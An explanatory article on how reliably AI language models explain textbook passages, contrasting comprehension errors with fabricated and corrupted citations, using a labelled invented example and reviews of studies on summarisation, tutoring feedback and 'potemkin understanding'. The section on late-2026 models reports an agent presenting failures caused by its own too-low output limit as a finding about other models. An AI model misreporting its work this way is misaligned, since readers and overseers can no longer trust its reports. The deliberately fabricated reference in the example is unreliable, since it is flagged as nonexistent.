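# Can AI systems reliably explain a textbook? Comprehension failures and hallucinated citations compared

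## How a language model explains a text and how it produces a reference

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it answers a question by producing one piece after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Students, teachers and researchers use them to summarise and explain textbook chapters, and often ask for further reading in the same message. The answer can explain the chapter clearly and correctly but include a reference to a paper that does not exist.

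Hallucination usually means plausible output that is false or that the source it should follow doesn't support. The invented paper is an example. Getting the chapter wrong, for example by reversing one of its claims, is a comprehension failure. A model uses different materials to explain a text than to produce a reference, which affects whether the invented paper is a sign that it also misunderstood the chapter.

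### A worked example

The following exchange is invented, but the concept and two of the papers are real. A reader pastes in a passage in the style of a psychology textbook and asks for an explanation and three references.

> Trying to recall something strengthens the memory of it, which is called the **testing effect**. In a typical experiment, students read a short text, then one group rereads it while another writes down as much as it can remember, without feedback. The rereaders do better on a final test given within minutes, but the group that practised recall does better if the test comes days later. Rereading still tends to leave students more confident, so their sense of progress is a poor guide to how they should study.

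The model, with no search tool, returns this:

> Recalling information helps you remember it, even if nobody tells you which answers were right. A few minutes after studying, students who reread the text remember more of it, but after a few days the students who practised recall are ahead. Rereading feels more effective than it is, so people may choose it for the wrong reason. If your exam is next week, closing the book and writing down what you remember should help you more than rereading.
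>
> - Roediger, H. L., & Karpicke, J. D. (2006). Test-enhanced learning: Taking memory tests improves long-term retention. *Psychological Science*, 17(3), 249–255.
> - Hartwell, M. J., & Oduya, P. (2012). Delayed recall practice and the durability of prose learning in secondary classrooms. *Journal of Educational Psychology*, 104(2), 311–326.
> - Karpicke, J. D., & Roediger, H. L. (2010). The critical importance of retrieval for learning. *Psychological Science*, 21, 966–968.

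The explanation is sound and keeps the condition about delay, which is probably the easiest part of the passage to miss. Saying that recall practice always beats rereading would be a comprehension failure, even in a well-written answer. The advice about next week's exam isn't in the passage but follows from it.

The opening reference is correct. *Test-enhanced learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) reports essentially the experiment that the passage describes, with final tests after five minutes, two days or a week. The Hartwell and Oduya entry is a fabricated citation, which attributes a nonexistent article to a real journal. The 2010 entry is a corrupted citation, which points to an identifiable real work but gets details wrong. *The critical importance of retrieval for learning* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2008) appeared in volume 319 of *Science*. The answer gives the correct authors, title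 and page numbers but the wrong year, journal and volume.

### Producing text one piece at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or some other short string of characters. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the passage, the request and any of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

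Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as nothing more than a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Here p(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. The same model can therefore predict text that people write and generate new text, which are different tasks. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind unprompted will mostly describe events that didn't happen.

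A language model produces references the same way, by predicting what comes next. After a journal name and volume number, an issue number in brackets and a page range are very likely to come next. The prediction step doesn't check whether an article occupies those pages.

A language model can plan ahead as well as improvise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet and found candidate rhyme words already active before the second line began. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) notes that people also speak one word at a time. Calling a model "autocomplete" therefore does not settle whether its explanations are good or show that its references must be false.

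Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, often to reduce hallucination. They want the model to abstain at times, either by declining to answer or by stating that the answer is unknown. The model in the example could have given the 2006 paper and stopped there. The statistical theory of hallucination addresses why models still guess after post-training.

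### Memory, supplied text and retrieval

Training sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its predictions. The information a model can reproduce from its weights alone is called its parametric memory. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) contrast this with text held outside the model in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for which they joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. In a small illustration of what parametric memory can hold, they gave BART, an early model that is tiny by present standards, only the opening words "The Sun" and no document to consult. It completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

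The weights can therefore hold a title, which is presumably how the model produced the correct reference in the worked example. But they do not hold one entry per work, as a library catalogue does. Many textbooks, lecture notes and articles describe the testing effect in different words, and all of them can help a model explain it. However, even someone who understands the effect perfectly cannot work out from it where Roediger and Karpicke published, or that the page range is 249–255. Kalai and Vempala class references among "arbitrary" facts, which no general rule determines.

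Once the passage is in the input, every token of the explanation depends on it, and the model can copy or paraphrase the condition about delay without recalling it. The model still needs its weights to process the passage, and what it learned about memory research in training can end up in the answer. A reader who asks for an explanation of the passage alone is relying on the model to leave that other knowledge out.

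Retrieval searches for text and adds it to the model's input. In Lewis and colleagues' system, one component converts the question into a list of numbers and compares it with similar lists for 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, each about 100 words long. The language model then receives the best matches along with the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler setup, in which an off-the-shelf search system fetched relevant Wikipedia text in advance and the researchers added it to the question.

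If the model in the example had used a bibliographic database instead of Wikipedia, its input could have included the record of the 2008 *Science* paper, and a wrong year would then have been a copying error. This only helps if the search runs, it returns the right record, and the model follows that record. Even when a model has a search tool, a particular reference may not have come from a search.

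### Hallucination relative to a document and relative to the world

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what one compares it with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a sentence placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

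The usual terms for these two standards are closed-domain and open-domain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines a closed-domain hallucination as one in which a model is told to use only the information in a given context but adds information that was not there. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input. A botched explanation of the supplied passage is a closed-domain hallucination, and the Hartwell and Oduya paper is an open-domain one.

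Some additions to an explanation are hard to classify. Suppose the explanation had added that a night's sleep strengthens the effect. The passage does not mention sleep, so it neither supports nor contradicts the addition. Liu and colleagues propose that an evaluator first specify the source of truth and a rule for resolving conflicts, then label each claim true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. If the passage is the only source of truth, the remark about sleep is unknown. They note that earlier work on summarisation counted unsupported additions as hallucinations even when they were true. Whether to count such additions seems to matter more for explanations than for summaries, because a teacher explaining a chapter will normally bring in examples from outside it, and an evaluator who penalised every one of them would reward dull paraphrase.

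Definitions of open-domain hallucination also differ. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) reserves the term "hallucination" for fabricated text with no grounding in the training data. On that definition, a model that repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains is wrong but not hallucinating, since the myth is in the data. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) also uses grounding, rather than factual accuracy, as its criterion. Applied strictly, this criterion would not count a corrupted citation as a hallucination if it had already appeared on the web. The published record is a more useful standard for a reader who wants to find the paper, and outsiders can consult it, which they often cannot do with the training data.

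The two standards also require very different checks. Someone who has the passage can compare the explanation with it sentence by sentence, and software can attempt the same. Kalai and Vempala observe that if closed-domain hallucinations can be detected by comparing the output with the source, they can be filtered out. A reference from parametric memory has no counterpart in the input, so checking it requires a catalogue, a database or the journal itself. Retrieval narrows this difference by putting the record in the input, where the reference can be compared with it.

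The request "explain this textbook" is therefore ambiguous. A reader who pastes in a chapter is asking the model to explain supplied text, while one who types only the title of a famous textbook is asking it to explain from memory. An answer from memory has the same weakness as a generated reference, since the input contains no page to compare it with. It may describe the testing effect well but misreport how the textbook's author presents it, because the model may be drawing on rival textbooks, reviews and lecture notes. For an obscure textbook, the model may have little to draw on beyond the words in the title.

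Even when the user uploads the book, a correct explanation of a famous chapter could have come from the page, from memory or from both. Some systems also cut long documents into chunks, much as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and give the model only the chunks that match the question. The model may then never receive the paragraph that contains a crucial condition.

### Accurate and reliable

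Accuracy is the proportion of explanations that are right. A student about to rely on one explanation also wants to know whether the model would be right again if asked a second time, if the question were reworded, or if it were about the next chapter.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The account was written for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, but much of it also applies to models that explain texts. To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times, score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over tasks. For example, two models might each explain ten chapters with 80% accuracy. One gets the same eight chapters right and the same two wrong every time, and scores 1. The other has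 an 80% chance of getting each chapter right, and scores about 0.36. A reader can learn which two chapters the first model gets wrong, but any of the second model's explanations might be wrong. A model that was wrong every time would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the questions that a model answers correctly in every wording and those it answers correctly in at least one, and calls the difference the reliability gap. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five wordings correctly would get all five right only about 59% of the time, but would almost always get at least one right. Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, which would make the gap smaller than in this example, but a test with a single wording could not detect it.

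Neither measure requires the model to repeat itself word for word. Two explanations of the testing effect can both be right even if they share almost no sentences. A correct reference can vary much less, so asking for it several times can reveal that the model is guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

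*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that decisions based on evaluations of agents change with the tasks sampled, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge, and recommends tying any reported failure rate to a specific version of the measurement. A good record on an introductory psychology textbook is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will explain a chapter full of statistical proofs.

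Rabanser and colleagues also include predictability, which is whether users can tell from a system's confidence when it is likely to fail. In the worked example, all three entries look like ordinary journal references, and the fabricated one is as detailed as the correct one, so a reader who does not look them up has no good way of telling which to trust.

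## How accurately models summarise and explain a text they are given

The explanation in the worked example kept the condition that recall practice works better when the test comes days later. Another explanation of the same passage might omit that condition, reverse it or include an invented reason for it. An evaluation that checks for only one of these mistakes can give a high score to an explanation that contains the others.

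### Five ways to get a text wrong

An explanation can contradict the text, add something the text doesn't support, leave out an important point, overstate the text's claims, or connect two ideas that the text keeps separate. An explanation of the passage on the testing effect could contain any of these five errors.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | "After a few days, students who reread the text remember more of it." |
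| Unsupported addition | "The effect is strongest in the morning." |
| Omission | The explanation leaves out that rereading tends to make students more confident. |
| Widened scope | "Recall practice always works better than rereading." |
| Wrong link | "Rereading helps on an immediate test because it makes students more confident." |

The wrong causal link is easy to miss because someone who checked the two halves of the sentence separately would find support for both in the passage. Rereaders do better on an immediate test and tend to feel more confident, but there is nothing in the passage about confidence causing the better score.

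Leaving things out reduces an explanation's coverage, which is the share of the text's important points it includes. The other four errors reduce its faithfulness, which is the degree to which the text supports its statements. A faithfulness score means little without a coverage score, because a single correct sentence about a long chapter would score perfectly on faithfulness despite being nearly useless as an explanation.

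Omission can also turn into one of the other errors. If a summary shortens "Recall practice works better if the test comes days later" to "Recall practice works better", it is wrong about a test five minutes later. It makes sense to count this as widened scope, since the reader has learned something false. By contrast, an explanation that never mentions confidence leaves a gap in the reader's knowledge but doesn't create a false belief.

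Research findings are especially easy to overgeneralise. "The drug reduced pain in 40 adults with arthritis" can become "The drug reduces arthritis pain", and then "People with arthritis should take the drug", with each version looking like an ordinary paraphrase of the one before. The first change drops the number of patients and presents a past result as a general truth, and the second turns a description into advice.

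### Additions, simplifications and mistakes in the book

Suppose the explanation adds that recall practice also helps people learn foreign vocabulary. This is true, and Karpicke and Roediger's 2008 paper reports it for Swahili words, but the passage only covers short texts. By a strict standard the addition is unsupported, though many teachers would welcome it. It would be false to write "The chapter shows that this works for vocabulary", and a student might then wrongly cite the chapter for it. The explanation can avoid this by saying "This also works for vocabulary", which makes no claim about the chapter.

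Similarly, a simplified statement can be vaguer than the original and still be faithful, but it can't be stronger. Telling a ten-year-old that "testing yourself helps you remember for longer" leaves out most of the passage but is correct. "Testing yourself is better than reading again" is just as simple, but it is wrong about the immediate test.

Google's experimental system Learn Your Way constantly has to simplify, because it rewrites textbook chapters to suit a student's school grade and interests. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025) shows a chapter on economic systems adapted for a soccer fan, which uses clubs buying and selling players as its example of a market. The soccer isn't in the original chapter, so a fair evaluator would check whether the original relationship between buyers, sellers and what people earn also holds in the new example.

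The same system produces an audio lesson in which one copy of the model plays a teacher and another plays a student who hasn't seen the chapter. The student may voice a common misconception, which the teacher can then correct. A sentence-by-sentence check would record the misconception as a contradiction, even if the lesson as a whole explained the chapter correctly.

The book can also be wrong. If a misprint in the passage gave the long-term advantage to the rereaders, an explanation that repeated it would be false even though it matched the text. Silently correcting the misprint would make the explanation true, but it would also misreport the book and confuse a student who went back to the page. The best explanation would give the book's claim and add that it looks like a mistake. Software that scores only agreement with the text might mark this explanation down.

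In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied feedback that GPT-4 wrote in a real course, based on the teachers' solutions to a practice statistics exam. One exercise asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021, which meant that households spent about 0.3021 euros more on holidays for every extra euro of income. The teachers' solution rounded this to "30 cents". Ten times, GPT-4 followed the solution too literally, marking the students' 0.3021 euros as wrong and giving 30 cents as the right answer.

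### Rewriting textbook chapters

Google's own evaluation of Learn Your Way is a fairly direct test of AI on textbook material. Martín and colleagues took ten sections from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, on topics including the Cold War, the immune system, Newton's third law and sleep. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, rewrote each section for three randomly chosen combinations of level and interest, such as seventh grade and basketball. It then turned the rewritten text into slides, audio lessons, mind maps, quizzes and other formats. Three education specialists rated each component on criteria including accuracy, coverage and emphasis, giving 1 if it met the criterion, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not.

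The overall experience averaged more than 0.90 on every criterion, and the AI-generated illustrations scored lowest of the components. These averages are good, but they don't show how many explanations were fully accurate. Even if no rater gave a zero, almost one in five ratings could be partial with an average just above 0.90.

The accuracy criterion also combines several of the errors in the table. To get full marks, a component had to be consistent with the source and connect its concepts correctly. A partial mark allowed minor inaccuracies or missing concepts, and a component could get zero for either contradicting the source or missing a major concept. A low accuracy rating would therefore not show whether the model said something false or left something out, even though the raters judged coverage separately.

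The raters were specialists in teaching, and the ten sections ranged from the Roman economy to the motion of spacecraft. Even an excellent teacher might miss a small mistake about orbits, particularly in fluent prose. Google both built and evaluated the system, so a repeat of the evaluation by outsiders, with subject specialists as raters, would be useful.

The team then ran a randomised trial with 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. All of them studied the same unfamiliar chapter on adolescent brain development for 20 to 40 minutes, half with Learn Your Way and half with an ordinary PDF reader. On a test straight afterwards, the Learn Your Way group averaged 77% and the PDF group 68%. The Learn Your Way group also did better on a short test three days later. Both differences had a p-value of 0.03, which means that gaps at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if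 the two tools worked equally well.

This is evidence that the system helps students learn, but not that it explains a chapter accurately. Every student in the Learn Your Way group used its quizzes, and the PDF reader had none, so the testing effect alone might have raised scores, even if the AI's explanations were no better than the original chapter or slightly worse. Martín and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which components helped. A student would also lose no marks for picking up a false claim about a detail the exam didn't cover.

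The students' own impressions don't show whether the explanations were accurate either, because a clear but wrong explanation can leave a reader feeling that they have understood a chapter. Of those who used Learn Your Way, 97% agreed that it had helped them understand the content well, but 87% of those who used the PDF reader said the same of it.

Miller, Haramaty and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform*, also report better learning with Learn Your Way than with a digital textbook, again among 60 US students. Three of the paper's seven authors worked on the 2025 paper, and the two designs are so similar that this may be the same trial written up for a journal. Counting it as an independent replication would be unwise.

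### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A summary has less room for qualifications than a rewrite of a whole section, so they are easily cut. To look for this, researchers compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, all in use in early 2025. Most of the ten drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, even when explicitly told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

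The researchers also compared the models' summaries directly with summaries by people. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the share of summaries with the problem divided by the share without it, so this ratio does not mean the models were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.25. The models' odds would then be about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of their summaries, a little under three times the human rate.

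Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so this kind of accuracy may not always improve with general ability. Newer models may do worse because people prefer crisp conclusions to hedged ones, and developers who train models on those preferences teach them to drop the hedges. More powerful models have come out since the researchers ran their tests, and they could do better or worse.

Some of this widening is probably harmless. Textbooks normally state well-supported findings in sentences like "Recall practice improves memory", and few readers would think that applies to every person in every situation. The same sentence is more misleading as a summary of one small experiment. Textbook authors have usually generalised a lot already, so a model has less opportunity to overgeneralise when it summarises a textbook than when it summarises a research paper. But textbooks still contain conditions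 like the one about delay, and dropping a single condition can make a theorem or a legal rule false.

### Detail and length

Length makes the task harder. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested this with 16 novels that averaged 101,000 tokens. They chose mostly books published after January 2025, so that the models could not have learned them in training. They split each book into chunks of about 4,000 tokens. For each chunk, GPT-4o listed the central themes, supporting ideas and specific details, then wrote questions that the chunk could answer. The models under test received the whole book and wrote a short summary in response to each of 814 questions.

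The six main models were two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. On questions about the book's deeper meaning, their answers included 76% to 90% of the central themes and 43% to 54% of the supporting ideas, but only 11% to 27% of the details. They did somewhat better with details of the plot, including 15% to 38% of them. Coverage of details was up to 10 percentage points lower for the middle of a book than for the beginning or end. Larger models covered more than smaller ones from the same company, but their coverage dropped about as much in the middle. Longer answers were no more complete than shorter ones.

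Leaving out details isn't always a fault, since a summary is meant to do that. A good answer to a question about a theme might need only two details out of ten, and this method would record the other eight as missing. The omissions matter more to a student who reads the summary instead of the chapter. The student may understand the main argument well but miss the definitions, figures and exceptions that an exam could ask about.

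The evaluation accepted 58% of the six models' sentences as faithful to the book on questions about meaning, and 55% on questions about plot. GPT-4o did best on meaning, with 64%. These scores are surprisingly low beside Google's ratings, but the evaluation was strict. It could reject a whole sentence for one wrong detail. It also compared each sentence only with the chunk of the book the question was based on, so it might have rejected true statements drawn from other chapters.

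Sentences that matched none of GPT-4o's listed facts were judged faithful least often, at 46% for questions about meaning and 27% for questions about plot. Deng and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to hallucination when they stray from the key facts. That may well be right, but the finding probably exaggerates how much the models invented, because an accurate sentence about a different part of the book would also match none of the listed facts and have no support in the chunk.

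GPT-4o listed the facts, wrote the questions and judged the answers, including its own. This could have helped it, although the researchers found that when it checked claims against a few pages, its judgements of faithfulness matched those of human experts 91.6% of the time on a sample of 600. When it used an older method to check sentences against a whole novel, the figure fell to 52.9%, barely better than guessing. A student who only needs help with one section of a textbook would probably do well to paste in that section alone.

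In a smaller comparison, Deng and colleagues gave some of the questions to two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version had extra training to reason before it answered. It covered about 7 percentage points less of the key information but scored about 13 points higher on faithfulness, so it is hard to say which version understood the books better.

Novels are also an imperfect substitute for textbooks. A textbook has headings, definitions and chapter summaries that help a model find the main points, while a novelist may deliberately hide them. But a late chapter of a physics textbook may use a symbol defined 200 pages earlier, and a model that missed the definition could get the whole chapter wrong.

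### Explaining a solution to a student

In the statistics course, GPT-4 had much less to read. Herklotz and colleagues ran the practice exam at the University of Munich in January 2024, using a June 2023 version of the model. For each exercise, the model received the question, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the correct solution, and wrote feedback in German. Seventy students took part, and the model wrote 2,389 pieces of feedback. The author who marks the real exam read every piece, and a colleague checked the flagged cases. After this check, 167 pieces (6.99%) had at least one error.

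The true rate could be lower under a narrower standard, since the authors flagged anything that might confuse a student in a first statistics course. It could also be higher, because the colleague looked only at feedback that the first reader had already flagged, so any errors the first reader missed were not counted.

The average also combines two very different error rates. About 11% of feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with less than 3% of feedback on correct answers. This is probably because the model can paraphrase the solution when an answer is correct, but has to work out what went wrong when it is not. The feedback was therefore less reliable for the students who most needed a good explanation.

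The errors clustered in particular exercises. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had none, while two accounted for 64 of the 167 pieces of faulty feedback. In one of those two, the exam introduced a new table partway through the questions, and in almost half of cases the model kept using the old one and gave the wrong quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. A teacher who checked only one piece of feedback on this exercise would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

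In the other exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but the model treated it as the number of children, even though the question defined it correctly. As a result, the model interpreted a regression coefficient as the effect of each additional child instead of the difference between households with and without children.

The chi-squared statistic, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, can be calculated in two valid ways. In 14 cases in an exercise on the statistic, the model showed the short formula from the teachers' solution but explained the steps of the longer method. A student would have struggled to match the explanation to the formula.

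Outright inventions were rare, appearing in fewer than five pieces of feedback. One example was the mention of birds and fish in an exercise about people who own cats or dogs. Most errors came from using the wrong part of the input or explaining a concept badly, so checking only for invented material would have missed nearly all of them.

Herklotz and colleagues also consider which errors students could catch for themselves. A student who lost a mark for writing 0.3021 euros instead of 30 cents would probably see that the answers are the same. It is much harder to notice the error when a fluent explanation confuses ordinal data, where the categories have an order, with nominal data, where they don't, as the model did eight times. In a later survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, but beginners are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of a new concept is correct.

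Even accurate feedback varied in how much it explained. On one multiple-choice question, some students who answered correctly learned only that their choices were right. Others who gave the same answer also learned why the remaining option was wrong, and one example also explained the concept behind the question. Students with full marks were less likely to receive this kind of conceptual explanation than students with none. That may be sensible, but a student who guessed correctly could miss an explanation they needed.

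GPT-4 was more than three years old by late 2026, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The 7% figure is best read as a result for one early model on one exam. Mistakes may still cluster around ambiguous questions and easily overlooked tables, since these can cause errors in better models too, though less often.

### Models in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help and with roughly the background information a new employee would get. Several tasks required a model to read a set of results and decide what mattered in them, which is also a large part of writing a good summary, though none involved explaining school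 material. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but were weaker at interpreting results.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. One of Astra's failures resembles the wrong links in the statistics feedback. In a small experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The figure was real, but Astra presented it as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own limit had caused the failures. Another model could summarise Astra's report accurately and still repeat the mistake.

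A second round in November tested the successors of both models and four others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings.

Epoch's standard covers design, judgement and originality as well as comprehension, so a model can fail it without misreading anything. A textbook chapter is also easier to summarise than raw results, because its author has already decided what matters and marked it with headings and bold type. Models are more likely to have the same difficulty when a student uploads lecture notes, a data set or several papers that disagree, and the model has to decide which points to put first.

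## Whether a correct explanation shows understanding

A faithful and complete explanation does not show that the model can apply the idea. It could produce a good account of the testing effect by recombining familiar sentences, much as a student can recite a definition without being able to use it. If so, the model might fail to recognise the effect in a case that no textbook describes, and it would answer follow-up questions less well than its explanation led the reader to expect.

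### A working definition

One way to make this testable is to define understanding by what it lets someone do. A person who understands a concept can explain it, and can usually do four other things, which the passage on the testing effect can illustrate:

- **Classify new cases.** One student plays a recorded lecture twice. Another plays it once and then writes down what she remembers. Only the second is practising recall.
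- **Produce examples.** Someone who understands the effect could design a way to learn the bones of the hand that relies on recall but doesn't use flashcards.
- **Answer follow-up questions.** A student whose test starts in five minutes should probably reread.
- **Notice errors.** A classmate's notes claim that the recall group did better because the researchers corrected its mistakes, but the passage describes practice without feedback.

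This definition doesn't settle how many cases a model must get right, or how hard they should be. Someone who classifies nine out of ten cases correctly understands a concept well enough for most purposes, and requiring ten out of ten would exclude many teachers. It also doesn't settle whether understanding requires something more, such as conscious awareness of what the words mean. A philosopher could accept that a model passes every such test and still deny that it understands anything. A student who wants help with a chapter mostly needs to know whether the model would pass these tests.

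People can be better at using what they know than at explaining it. Most speak their first language correctly but would struggle to state its grammatical rules. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o, one of nine models tested on a second-year university course. GPT-4o earned the top grade, which required code that passed every test and followed the instructions, on 69.8% of the programming homework, but it solved 58.4% of the conceptual questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and some of the conceptual questions tested more than explanation because they asked for a proof or for the result of running a program.

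### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite gap, where a model defines a concept correctly but can't use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem about a cat in winter. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it recognised that they don't rhyme.

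GPT-4o could therefore state the rule and compare the two sounds, but it didn't use both abilities when it filled the gap. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the neighbouring lines instead of the first one. A person might blurt out the same word and then take it back, so this example alone can't show whether GPT-4o misunderstood the rhyme scheme or just failed to check its answer.

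The main experiment covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. Each model defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct.

The model then did three more tasks, and the results counted only where it had defined the concept correctly. In the classification task, it judged whether an example fitted the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that met extra requirements. In the editing task, it changed an existing example to make it fit or not fit the concept.

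The models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55, but this is double the share of wrong answers, scaled so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified 27.5% of the examples, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Error rates ranged from 23.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for Qwen2-VL.

The results varied a lot between subjects. The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among the seven models, with the classification scores halved to give ordinary error rates.

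| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20–33% | 17–67% | 25–58% |
| Game theory | 9–27% | 22–100% | 31–51% |
| Psychological biases | 31–41% | 0–27% | 0–64% |

Some of these ranges rest on very few answers. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the two models that failed every generation task in game theory gave at most nine wrong answers each. Still, the models wrote good examples of psychological biases but often disagreed with psychologists about whether a real person's post showed one, while in game theory they were better at judging examples than at building them. How well a model seems to understand a concept can depend heavily on the task used to test it.

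A second experiment tested whether models' answers were consistent. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original labels about 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did about 31% of the time. The rate was about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before they answer.

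This fits the idea that some failures came from answering without checking. But extra reasoning didn't help with everything. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't do this extra reasoning, failed 36%.

### The inference from human exams

Mancoridis and colleagues also use these results to argue that exams written for people are not valid tests of models. A teacher can't ask a student about every haiku, but a few questions are usually enough, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every example, so a short exam will reveal the misunderstanding.

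The paper states this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text that might be relevant to a concept. An interpretation f labels each one as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all of a concept's keystone questions correctly must understand the whole concept, because none of the ways people misunderstand it would produce all the right answers. A model might misunderstand it in some other way that still gives the right answer to every keystone question but wrong answers elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding. Human exams are therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways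 that people do.

The logic is sound, but its assumption about people is doubtful. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The definition of f also doesn't allow for slips. Someone who miscounts the syllables in one haiku has an interpretation that differs from f*, and so doesn't understand haiku by the paper's definition.

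Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition alone may be too weak a sign of understanding, so they ran a simulation with a stricter test. A model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They counted it as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The share that did so rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% when the model also had to classify four examples. This is a modest improvement, but getting ten answers in a row right is demanding even for a model that is usually right.

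A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. They judged that the failures included mistakes nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is a fair example, but other tasks were much harder. For Pareto optimality, a model might have to invent a game with nine outcomes, use no payoff twice, and make exactly four of the outcomes Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Many economics students who understand the concept would probably get this wrong on their first attempt.

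Some of the marking is also open to question. The psychological cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the one chosen by at least two of three psychologists. A model's answer that differed from theirs may have misjudged the bias, or it may have been a reasonable reading of an ambiguous post.

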